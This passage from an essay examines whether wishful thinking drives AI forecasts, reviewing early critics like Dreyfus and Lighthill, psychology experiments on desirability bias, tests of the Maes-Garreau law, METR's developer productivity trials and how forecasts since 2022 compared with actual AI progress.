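The most substantial early criticism came from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose RAND Corporation paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) compared what researchers had announced with what their programs did. A leading authority had praised a program for discovering a geometrical proof that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed. Pappus had published the proof in about AD 300, and the theorem, that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, is one of the first that students learn. In 1958 Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had announced a chess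 program, which a ten-year-old novice beat in 35 moves two years later.

Dreyfus found that in game playing, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition, a quick success led to large claims, and then progress stopped. He quoted the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who explained that translation researchers had solved many problems in the first years and felt that a working system was close, but they had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. By 1965 five American agencies had spent about $16 million on translation research. Dreyfus also quoted Anthony Oettinger, who built the first mechanical dictionary and criticized both over-zealous propagandists and the "wishful thinking of potential users" who wanted translations.

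Dreyfus thought progress had stopped because programs of the time left out some of the ways people think. A good chess player notices that one part of the board looks promising without examining every move (he called this fringe consciousness). Someone solving a problem sees which features matter (the discrimination of essence from accident), and a listener uses the situation to understand an ambiguous sentence without listing all its meanings (ambiguity tolerance). He concluded that activities requiring these abilities were beyond digital computers and would have to wait for machines "of an entirely different sort", for which the human brain was the only model.

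Papert (1968) answered Dreyfus in an angry and often funny MIT memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which headed one part "Computers Can't Play Chess" and the next "Nor Can Dreyfus". Dreyfus had written that no program could play even amateur chess, and by 1967 a new MIT program had beaten him easily. The defeat was embarrassing and showed that his information about chess programs had gone out of date within about two years. It didn't refute his doubts about Simon and Newell's deadline, which was for a program to beat the world champion.

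Papert's stronger objection was about quantity. Even if a task was too much for the computers of 1965, a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might manage it. He complained that Dreyfus's theory had "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Dreyfus also tended to assume that if the obvious procedure for a task was too slow, every procedure would be.

Papert was right about what digital computers could do, and Dreyfus was most wrong about it. They now play chess better than anyone and handle ambiguous language well. Armstrong and colleagues still judge Dreyfus's paper astonishingly prescient for 1965. He foresaw that the optimism would fade and that ambiguity and context would be the obstacles. They think he erred mainly by taking his conclusions too far, as when he suggested that computers might be near their limit. Later researchers overcame the obstacles he described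 mostly by training neural networks on examples instead of writing rules by hand, which supports his criticism of hand-written rules. But the networks run on digital computers, which he had thought unsuitable.

Papert was wrong to deny that AI was stagnating. He compared it to aviation, where engineers had moved on from building whole aeroplanes to solving specialised problems, and said outsiders mistook this maturity for failure. Within a few years, many AI researchers admitted that methods that worked on simplified problems did not work on larger ones.

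Papert also had an explanation for Dreyfus's popularity: "So many people praise his papers because they like his conclusions." He thought it cowardly to comfort humanists with the idea that computers could never enter their territory. Oettinger and Papert had each diagnosed wishful thinking, on opposite sides of the debate. Both were talking mainly about the audience's wishes, which can make a claim popular but don't explain why an expert made it.

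### Lighthill on the motives of robot builders

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to assess AI research, and it published his report in 1973. He approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain, but he objected to the work that was supposed to connect them, which he called building robots. His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion: as a problem grows, the number of possibilities multiplies so fast that a program that succeeds on a small example cannot handle a realistic one.

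He also suggested a motive for building robots. He had heard it said that men do laborious creative work, including science, to compensate for being unable to bear children. If so, he wrote, building robots might be the ideal compensation. He called the hypothesis highly uncertain, but offered as evidence that researchers usually designed their robots for something like a child's world, with games, puzzles, picture books and towers of blocks.

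Researchers chose toy worlds, such as sets of blocks, because of the combinatorial explosion, the problem Lighthill was describing. A program that must consider every possible sequence of actions is practical only if there are few objects and few things to do with them. Lighthill's speculation about other reasons for the blocks gave his opponents a reason to think he wasn't serious, and his technical argument would have been just as strong without it.

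McCarthy replied in a 1974 review that Lighthill's categories left out AI's main scientific activity, the study of how any system could represent information and solve problems, whether or not it resembled a brain or had an immediate use. He conceded that AI research had serious faults, but thought Lighthill had missed them.

The critic's side had a motive too. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important in the country. This is a good reason to wonder whether the council wanted a balanced assessment, but it doesn't affect whether the possibilities in a large problem multiply too fast for a computer to search.

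### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The promises of the 1980s boom were narrower and centered on expert systems. An expert system was a program containing several hundred rules that a specialist interviewer had drawn from an expert, such as a doctor or chemist. Edward Feigenbaum, the leading promoter of these systems, held that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional's decisions.

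Some of these programs worked. The computer maker DEC used XCON, which began with 480 rules, to turn customers' orders into lists of parts. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. But Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* reports that by 1989 the company needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Most firms couldn't afford that, and people who could maintain the software were even scarcer than the experts it was meant to replace.

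Japan's $500 million Fifth Generation project was more ambitious. The government wanted new hardware within ten years, and software that would let people communicate with computers in ordinary language. By 1992 its engineers had built parallel computers designed for logical inference, and programming tools for them, but few people outside the project used either, and conversation with computers was still decades away. The American response did little better. Its military programme abandoned its flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle, at the end of 1987, although some of the research it funded later proved useful.

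Some researchers worried about a collapse before it happened. At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott told an audience that was profiting from the boom about a "deep unease" among AI researchers who had been in the field for more than a few years. He described a worst case, which he said some people called the "AI Winter", in which the military vehicles and the Japanese project failed, start-up companies closed and everyone hurriedly renamed their research. He thought it unlikely, but much of it happened within five years.

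Little of this excitement was about machines with human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that researchers searching for published forecasts of such machines found only three from between 1971 and 1992. All three were extrapolations of computing power to the level of the human brain, and none had much to do with expert systems. So the 1980s provide good evidence that companies and governments overpay for fashionable software, but very little evidence against forecasts of human-level AI.

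### How many people believed the bold forecasts

Muehlhauser concludes that AI hype peaked between 1956 and about 1973, and that the extreme forecasts came from a few prominent people. Most early AI papers gave no dates. Muehlhauser had previously run MIRI, which warns about superhuman AI, so he might have been glad to find that the field's history of false alarms was exaggerated. But he quotes the forecasts at length and concedes that he might have shared the optimism if he had spent fewer than 15 hours studying the subject at the time. He thinks that with more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with the sceptics.

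The earliest survey supports him up to a point. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. Michie published the results the next year:

| Time until adult human-level intelligence | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

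The first group was wrong. The last and largest group looks right, because few people would say that computers had reached that level by 2022. Most of the respondents did not expect thinking machines by the 1980s, which counts against the claim that AI researchers as a body did. However, the survey came at the end of the optimistic period, when many projects had already disappointed. The respondents might have given much earlier dates in 1960, but nobody has a survey from then.

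In Communications of the ACM, Haigh disputes the usual history, in which funders lost patience and a first AI winter lasted from about 1974 to 1980. Membership of SIGART, the main association of AI researchers, nearly tripled in what were supposedly the worst years, from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Its parent body, which covers all of computer science, grew by less than half over nearly a decade. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books.

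These figures measure interest in the field, which can attract students even while its laboratories lose money. Moravec, who recalled the cuts, worked at Stanford, one of the few places that had received large military grants with few conditions. Haigh accepts that such places may have suffered, and suggests that memoirs by people who worked there became the history of the whole field. The cuts also had causes besides broken promises. In 1973 the US Congress, worried about military influence on universities, barred the Defense Department's research agency from funding work without a direct military use. Haigh thinks there was a real winter, but dates it from the late 1980s, after the expert systems failed.

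### Whether wishes are needed to explain the errors

Bad forecasts are not by themselves evidence of wishful thinking. Nobody in 1957 knew how much computing power intelligence required, and misjudging it is enough to make the predicted date very wrong.

Suppose computing power is the only obstacle to some task, and available power doubles every two years. A forecaster who expects success in ten years is allowing for five doublings, a 32-fold increase. If the task needs a million times the current power, that takes about 20 doublings, or 40 years, so the forecast is 30 years too early. Simon and Newell's forecast about chess was wrong by the same amount. A factor of a million is realistic, since Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, a leading computer of the late 1950s. Yet the Dartmouth proposal held that the major obstacle was "not lack of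 machine capacity" but the inability to write good enough programs. As late as 1961, Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas.

Ignorance explains why the errors were large, but not why nearly all the famous wrong forecasts were too early. People who are merely ignorant should guess too late about as often as too early.

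Bar-Hillel's account of translation gives one reason the forecasts were wrong. Researchers start with the problems they can solve, so their early rate of success is a poor guide to how they will do on the rest. By 1957 Newell, Simon and Shaw's program had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous work of logic, and someone with no stake in AI might also have concluded that the rest of reasoning would follow. People also judged difficulty by what they found hard themselves. Logic and chess seemed to require the most intelligence, while recognising a face or understanding a joke seemed easy because everyone can do it. Researchers learned only by trying that the reverse was true for computers.

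Another reason is that people remember the boldest forecasts. Scientists who expect nothing dramatic for 50 years seldom publish papers saying so, and journalists rarely quote those who do.

Armstrong and colleagues also mention research showing that managers estimate the length of projects fairly well, as long as they are not directly involved in them. Wishes may contribute to people's tendency to misjudge their own projects, but the same bias affects people planning a kitchen as well as those trying to build AI, so it doesn't require a fear of death or a religious inheritance.

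Some evidence points to a more self-interested bias. Moravec's "web of increasing exaggeration", which Garvey documents, describes researchers who promised more because they needed grants. But that explains what they wrote in proposals, and they may have believed something more sober. Dreyfus accused Newell, Shaw and Simon of keeping silent while their chess program lost and then, three years later, reporting a success in a restricted kind of endgame. Papert called the charge outrageous and said that Simon's papers were models of self-criticism. Even Dreyfus acknowledged that in 1962 Newell had published a frank list of problems their programs had not solved. When researchers report their failures in one paper and overlook them in another, this may reflect motivated reasoning or just a lack of time.

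The optimists also changed their minds. By 1977 McCarthy was saying that human-level AI might take anywhere from five to 500 years, and that it needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. If the optimism had been only wishful thinking, the failures should have changed it less. McCarthy's wide range was also the right kind of answer. Armstrong and colleagues argue that people can often forecast progress that comes from steady effort, but not progress that depends on new ideas. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, still unproved when they wrote in 2014, and they asked how anyone could predict when it would be proved. The early forecasters' worst mistake was to give narrow date ranges for something that still depended on new ideas.

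Some of the forecasters' colleagues had the same information but avoided their mistake. At a panel discussion in 1961, Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, said that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which large groups of components worked together and no single component had an easily described job. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories who admitted he was no expert on computers, described the limits of existing programs to the 1961 panel. McCarthy called Pierce's general picture "almost completely false". Minsky offered bets on what the IBM 704 would eventually be able to read, and Pierce asked how long they would have to wait.

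Unlike Pierce, McCarthy and Minsky were building their careers on AI. Ambition may have biased their judgement, but they may equally have gone into AI because they already thought it would succeed soon. A single panel can't show whether the optimism or the career came first.

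## Whether forecasts follow the forecaster's wishes

Wishful thinking is easier to test in large groups than in individuals such as McCarthy and Minsky. If wishes drive forecasts, people should think an outcome is more likely when someone gives them a reason to want it. Forecasters with a lot to gain from a technology should also predict that it will arrive sooner than equally well-informed people with little to gain do.

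### Experiments on wishing

Psychologists also call wishful thinking *desirability bias*. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed the experiments and found less evidence for the bias than its reputation suggests.

They left out studies that showed only a link between hopes and expectations. In 1932, for example, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win the American presidential election, while 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Some voters may have believed what they wanted to, but others may have learned something about a candidate that made them both like him and rate his chances highly, or they may have backed the man who already looked likely to win. To rule out these explanations, an experimenter has to control which outcome each participant wants.

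Many of the experiments use packs of cards. Participants know what share of a pack is picture cards, and they predict whether they will draw one. A picture card wins them a point with some packs and loses them one with others. In the first such study, from 1951, one pack had only 10% picture cards. Almost half of the children predicted a picture card when it would win a point, and none did when it would lose one. The gap was smaller among adults in a later version, who predicted the marked card 61% of the time when they wanted it and 48% when they didn't. Krizan and Windschitl pooled 12 samples of adults and found that wanting an outcome multiplied the odds of predicting it by 2.26. At that ratio, if 40% of people would predict a card they didn't want, about 60% would predict it if they did.

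The effect disappeared when experimenters asked for a probability. Across nine samples, the probabilities people gave for wanted and unwanted outcomes differed by an average of 0.01 standard deviations, and psychologists consider 0.2 small. People who know that half the cards are pictures apparently say "50%" whatever they hope for. When they have to name one outcome, both are equally likely, so their hopes can influence the choice. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues call this biased guessing, and their five later experiments in *The desirability bias in predictions* supported it.

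Few experiments have tested more realistic events. Krizan and Windschitl could average the results of only five, and the average effect of wanting an outcome was small, at 0.20 standard deviations. In two of them, people rated their own newly formed team's chances in a darts contest 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. In another, participants would earn more if a teammate won a trivia quiz. They were too optimistic about the teammate's chances in easy categories, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic in hard ones, such as baroque music, but overall they didn't favour the teammate.

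Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) responded to this review with a study of football fans, who care deeply about the result. According to the summary on MindBlog (2011), the fans were as over-optimistic after four months of seeing how their predictions turned out as after four weeks, and their optimism was tied to how much they wanted each outcome. The researchers couldn't assign people a favourite team, so they had to rely on statistical controls. But the result suggests that a strong and lasting wish may influence forecasts more than the chance to win a few dollars in a laboratory.

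Krizan and Windschitl expected forecasts to be less biased than other judgements because forecasters know that events may prove them wrong. Someone who predicts human-level AI for 2045 has little reason to worry about that. The date is also partly a guess, since nobody knows everything needed to build such a machine. The experiments therefore give more reason to distrust a single confident date than a carefully stated probability, but they don't justify assuming that the distortion is large.

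### Just in time for the forecaster

The best-known claim about wishful forecasts of AI is the Maes-Garreau law, that people predict a technology they hope for will arrive shortly before the end of their own expected lifetime. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named it in 2007 after MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the evidence for the law to a story Kelly heard from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Maes had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. She plotted the predicted dates against the years in which the forecasters would turn 70. According to Brooks, the two matched for every forecaster, so the technology would arrive "just in the nick of time". But nobody kept the data, so we can't check how many people she found or how close the matches were. Kelly's own small search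 for predictions of the singularity supported only a much weaker claim, that many people expect AI within their lifetime.

Individual cases are easy to find. Kurzweil, born in 1948, will be 81 in 2029, the year he has long given for human-level AI. I. J. Good, born in 1916, would have been 61 at the date he gave in 1962 for an ultraintelligent machine, and 77 at the date he gave in 1970. Testing the law requires a collection of forecasts that were not chosen to illustrate it.

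Researchers working for MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, assembled such a collection by searching the literature since 1950. They found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some kind of date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, describe how Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the middle of a range, or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance. If someone had dated only a less capable or a superhuman machine, he used that date unchanged. The results are therefore rough, and they leave out people who thought AI impossible, who gave no date.

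A forecaster who followed the law exactly and expected to die at 80 would predict a 50-year wait for AI at age 30 and a 20-year wait at age 60. Among such forecasters, the correlation between age and predicted wait would be -1, the lowest possible value. AI Impacts calculated the correlation in the MIRI data and got -0.017. Older forecasters did tend to predict shorter waits, but the tendency was so weak that a forecaster's age was practically useless for guessing their prediction.

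Sotala also compared the predicted dates with the forecasters' lifespans, assuming each would live to 80. Of 65 usable predictions, 31 put human-level AI before the forecaster's death and 34 after it. When he counted only each person's earliest prediction, 19 fell before death and 27 after. These results also count against a looser version of the law, in which people merely hope to see AI in their lifetime, because most of these forecasters expected to miss it.

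The predicted dates don't cluster near the forecaster's expected year of death, as they would if the law held. Armstrong's post *AI timeline predictions* (2012) reports that only 6 of 37 predictions, or 16%, were within five years of it. The published paper, using a larger set, gives 12 of 55, or 22%. If the dates had been spread evenly from 30 years before the forecaster's expected death to 30 years after it, about 18% would have fallen in that window.

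These results are good evidence against the law for human-level AI, but it could still hold for mind uploading. The supposed motive is a wish to escape death, which uploading might make possible but human-level AI by itself would not. Maes's lost data were about uploading, so the MIRI database doesn't contradict her. AI Impacts thinks the law might also hold for the singularity, which many believers expect to end ageing. Forecasters who think human-level AI would lead to immortality within a few years have the same motive, but the database doesn't separate them from those who don't expect this.

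### Experts, non-experts and a spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that AI is always about 20 years away. Forecasters might have a different motive for choosing that date, since they get credit for working on something important and will probably have retired before anyone can hold them to it. In the data, 34% of experts and 39% of non-experts predicted a wait of 16 to 25 years. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without AI were distributed in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from failed past predictions.

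The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Katja Grace (2016) pointed out that the public spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. One column recorded how each forecaster had reached the prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority", which could mean either that an expert had relied on intuition or that a non-expert had relied on experts. This label appeared on 62 predictions, the same number that the paper had attributed to experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had apparently misread the column.

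Five people, including Kurzweil, Moravec and Good, had therefore been on both sides of the comparison. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general AI, had counted as a non-expert, and Brad Darrach, the journalist whose *Life* article Minsky disowned, as an expert.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by what the forecasters did for a living:

| Group | Predicted a wait of 10 to 25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
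|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People working on general AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse.

Bias would explain the difference. People who have staked their careers on general AI want it to arrive while they can still enjoy the success, and this may affect how they read the evidence. Self-selection would explain it equally well. Suppose 270 of 1,000 AI researchers expect general AI in 10 to 25 years, and these 270 are three times as likely as their colleagues to go and work on it. They would then make up 53% of the people working on it, almost exactly the figure in the table, even if no one had changed their mind. People who study general AI may also know more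 about how close it is.

The database also underrepresents people who don't expect human-level AI soon, because they seldom publish a date. Surveys reduce this problem but don't remove it. When Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* about when they expected human-level AI, Hubert Dreyfus, a famous sceptic of AI, refused to take part, so his opinion is missing from their averages. Answers also differed between groups of respondents. Asked to assume that human-level AI will exist at some point, people from a conference on general AI gave a median 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of its arrival, while the most-cited AI researchers gave a median of 50%.

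*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still cites a tendency to predict that AGI is 15 to 25 years away, but notes that little data supports the claim. The review's own figures fit the pattern badly. In a 2022 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, which was 38 years away. A year later, the median date was 2047, only 24 years away. If researchers always gave the same number of years, the median date would have moved to 2061.

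### Do people who expect good things expect them sooner?

AI Impacts suggested testing for wishful thinking more directly by asking people both when they expect human-level AI and whether they think it will be good. If wishful thinking shapes their forecasts, people who look forward to human-level AI should give earlier dates than people who dread it. Recent surveys come close to this test, but none of those discussed here settles the question.

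AI researchers are hard to sort into the hopeful and the fearful. In the largest of these surveys, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023. About 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Someone with such mixed expectations has reasons to want human-level AI soon and also to want it delayed.

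The wording of a question can also affect a forecast more than any plausible wish. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked about machines that could fully automate every occupation, which is nearly the same achievement, they gave the same chance by 2116, 69 years later.

The best test of whether wishes affect predicted dates comes from the general public. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked 1,026 Swedes in 2024 whether each of six possible results of AI would happen and, if so, when. Respondents who expected higher living standards early also tended to expect mass unemployment early, with a correlation of 0.59 between the dates. If people brought good news forward and put bad news off, this correlation should have been negative. The dates for every pair of outcomes were positively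 correlated, including higher living standards and a superintelligence beyond human control, at 0.53. People seem to have a general sense of how fast AI is moving, which they apply to both the outcomes they want and those they fear.

The Swedish data allow another check on the Maes-Garreau law. If the law holds, older people should expect medical breakthroughs sooner than the young do, because they have the most to gain from early ones. The correlation between age and the expected date of such breakthroughs was only -0.07, too small to distinguish from chance. The two outcomes that older people did expect significantly sooner were mass unemployment (-0.13) and uncontrollable superintelligence (-0.19), both unwelcome.

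Wishes may still have influenced whether people expected an outcome at all. The researchers classed nearly half the sample as optimists, most of whom expected better medicine and higher living standards. Only 21% of the optimists expected mass unemployment, compared with 70% of a more worried group, and 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence, compared with 65%. This resembles the card experiments, where wishes affected yes-or-no predictions more than estimates. But it is only a correlation, and people may like AI because they already expect it to do good. The correlations between dates also leave out everyone who answered "never", because only people who said an outcome would happen gave a date for it.

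A single overall attitude could also produce such groupings. AI Impacts' *Against a General Factor of Doom* suggests that people often form a general impression of how bad a subject like climate change is, then use it to answer every specific question about the subject. Someone with a gloomy impression of AI might call it both dangerous and imminent without having considered the date separately. Wishful thinking would instead make gloomy people expect AI later, so the two effects could partly cancel out in a survey.

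Experts who fear AI don't seem to comfort themselves by believing it is far off. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.86, academics 3.18 and people in industry 2.93. Most of the safety researchers also wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", so wishful thinking about dates doesn't easily explain their answers. Selection does, since few people who think AGI is a century away go to work on its dangers. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers.

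Field found a pattern that looks more like motivated reasoning among experts who wanted AGI soon. They tended to agree that its catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could simply switch off a machine that behaved badly. They may have played down the risks because they wanted the technology, or they may have wanted it because they had concluded that the risks were small, which would be reasonable.

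Social pressure can work against early dates as well. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts how likely computers were to have minds, in the sense of having experiences, by 2040, and to guess the median answer in their own professional group. Experts on AI research and policy guessed 32% on average, but the actual median was 50%. The survey may have attracted people with unusually early dates. Alternatively, experts may keep such dates to themselves for fear of looking foolish, so that each overestimates how sceptical the others are.

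### Judging tools already in use

Unlike a forecast about 2045, a belief about today's work can already be checked. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether programmers could tell how much AI was helping them. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each.

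| Who estimated | Effect of AI on the time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts, in advance | 38% less |
| Developers, in advance | 24% less |
| Developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

AI slowed the developers down, but they finished the study believing it had sped them up. They forecast fairly accurately which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and searching for information, but more time writing instructions to the AI, waiting for it and checking what it produced. They accepted less than 44% of its suggestions.

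This is over-optimism, but it may not be wishful thinking. The outside experts had less at stake than the developers and could earn money for an accurate forecast, yet they were further off. They also had reason to expect a benefit, because earlier experiments on simpler tasks had found that AI made programmers considerably faster. Some developers said that AI made the work less effortful, and easier work can feel quicker. Either way, the result is a reason to doubt forecasts based on the forecaster's own experience of using AI, since these developers had spent many hours with the tools and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

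The slowdown itself is out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet on large projects they already knew extremely well, and the range of uncertainty was 2% to 39% more time. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. The results, published in February (METR 2026), suggest a speedup, though the ranges of uncertainty for both groups of developers include no effect. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and another 47 developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

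METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because of the same kind of selection that affects surveys of forecasters. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out tasks they would have hated to do without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI was most useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

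In the second trial, the developers had some idea of which tasks AI would help with, even if they estimated the size of the benefit poorly. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted that AI would help substantially.

In the spring of 2026 METR also asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gain on METR's three measures of the work's value was 1.4 to 2 times. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building an elaborate chart. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two measures. It could see the public work of two of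 them, and judged that both had exaggerated.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the first trial may have made them more accurate or too cautious, or AI may be less useful for their work. Nobody can tell which without an independent measure of their output.

### A study that could separate wish from knowledge

To test whether wishes influence AI forecasts, researchers would have to change what people want without changing what they know. They could ask AI researchers for the probability that an AI system will pass a specified test by the end of the following year. A random half of the participants would receive a prize if a system passed, and the other half would receive the same prize if none did. Everyone would see the same evidence and be paid extra for accuracy. If the first group gave higher probabilities, the wish for the prize would be the only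 likely reason.

Participants must not be able to influence the result, which excludes people who work on the systems in question. The organisers should recruit and pay researchers regardless of their opinions, so that sceptics don't stay away as Dreyfus did. They should ask for probabilities rather than bets, because people may avoid betting against their own prize for reasons unrelated to how likely they think it is. The study would also need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, the average in the realistic experiments. That is nearly twice as many as took part in all five of those experiments together, but far fewer than answered the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

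A second experiment could test hopes closer to those critics have in mind. All participants would estimate when engineers will build a particular machine. Half would first read that it would probably lead to treatments for ageing, and the other half that it would probably put most people out of work. If hope makes people predict earlier dates, the first group should give earlier ones. Both groups would need the same precise description of the machine, because a question's wording can greatly affect the answers.

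A lifelong wish not to die is a stronger motive than a prize or a paragraph about medicine, so finding no effect from either wouldn't rule out wishful thinking in someone like Kurzweil. To do that, researchers would have to question the same forecasters every year and record their health, investments and jobs along with their predicted dates. Some forecasters will fall seriously ill, and others will sell their shares in AI companies. These events change what a person has to gain from AI but add almost nothing to what they know about how to build it. If their predicted dates then changed while those of equally well-informed colleagues didn't, it would be reasonable to attribute the change to their wishes.

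## How forecasts made since 2022 turned out

Enough AI forecasts from the past few years have come due to check, and most of those underestimated what AI would be able to do. The best-known early forecasters expected too much too soon, and recent forecasts should have erred in the same direction if hope, money or group loyalty still inflated expectations in general.

### A tournament that ended before ChatGPT

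In the summer of 2022, 169 people entered the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest in forecasting threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on political and economic events. The others were specialists in subjects the questions covered, such as AI, climate change and pandemics. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that helped others forecast better. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

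By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. On four of them AI did much better than either group had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of school competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
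| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so giving a low probability to something that then happens isn't proof of bad judgement. But all four surprises were in the same direction. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the specialists' figures about 1 in 500. But any general advance in language models would raise all the scores together, so the results are better evidence of one large misjudgement about the pace of AI than of four separate ones.

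In an earlier, smaller contest, AI experts and superforecasters also guessed too low. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, collected their forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023, and the real result on MATH was at the extreme upper end of what they had thought possible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that by the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters were still guessing too low.

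The superforecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general, and they were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and carbon removal. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes, and the specialists' was 600,000, about 60 times the actual amount.

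Wishful thinking would explain why forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in hydrogen. Almost everyone wants cheap clean energy, and many people at a contest about catastrophes must have dreaded rapid progress in AI. But forecasters would have made the same errors, whatever they wanted, if they had expected both technologies to advance at some ordinary pace. A company can improve a language model within months by training it with more chips and data, while a hydrogen producer has to build plants, connect them to power and find customers.

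Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Expecting little change works well for most subjects, but it made forecasts about AI less accurate because the trend was steep.

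### Eighteen months of forecasts about AI

The tournament's forecasts predate ChatGPT, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared more recent forecasts with actual progress in the 18 months up to October 2026. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had also underestimated it, and that only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic.

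| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd, well above the average forecast) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
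| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Axios reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, $20 billion less than earlier reports had said. Even with this lower figure, OpenAI and Anthropic together are well past $90 billion, since Todd gives about $65 billion for Anthropic in September.

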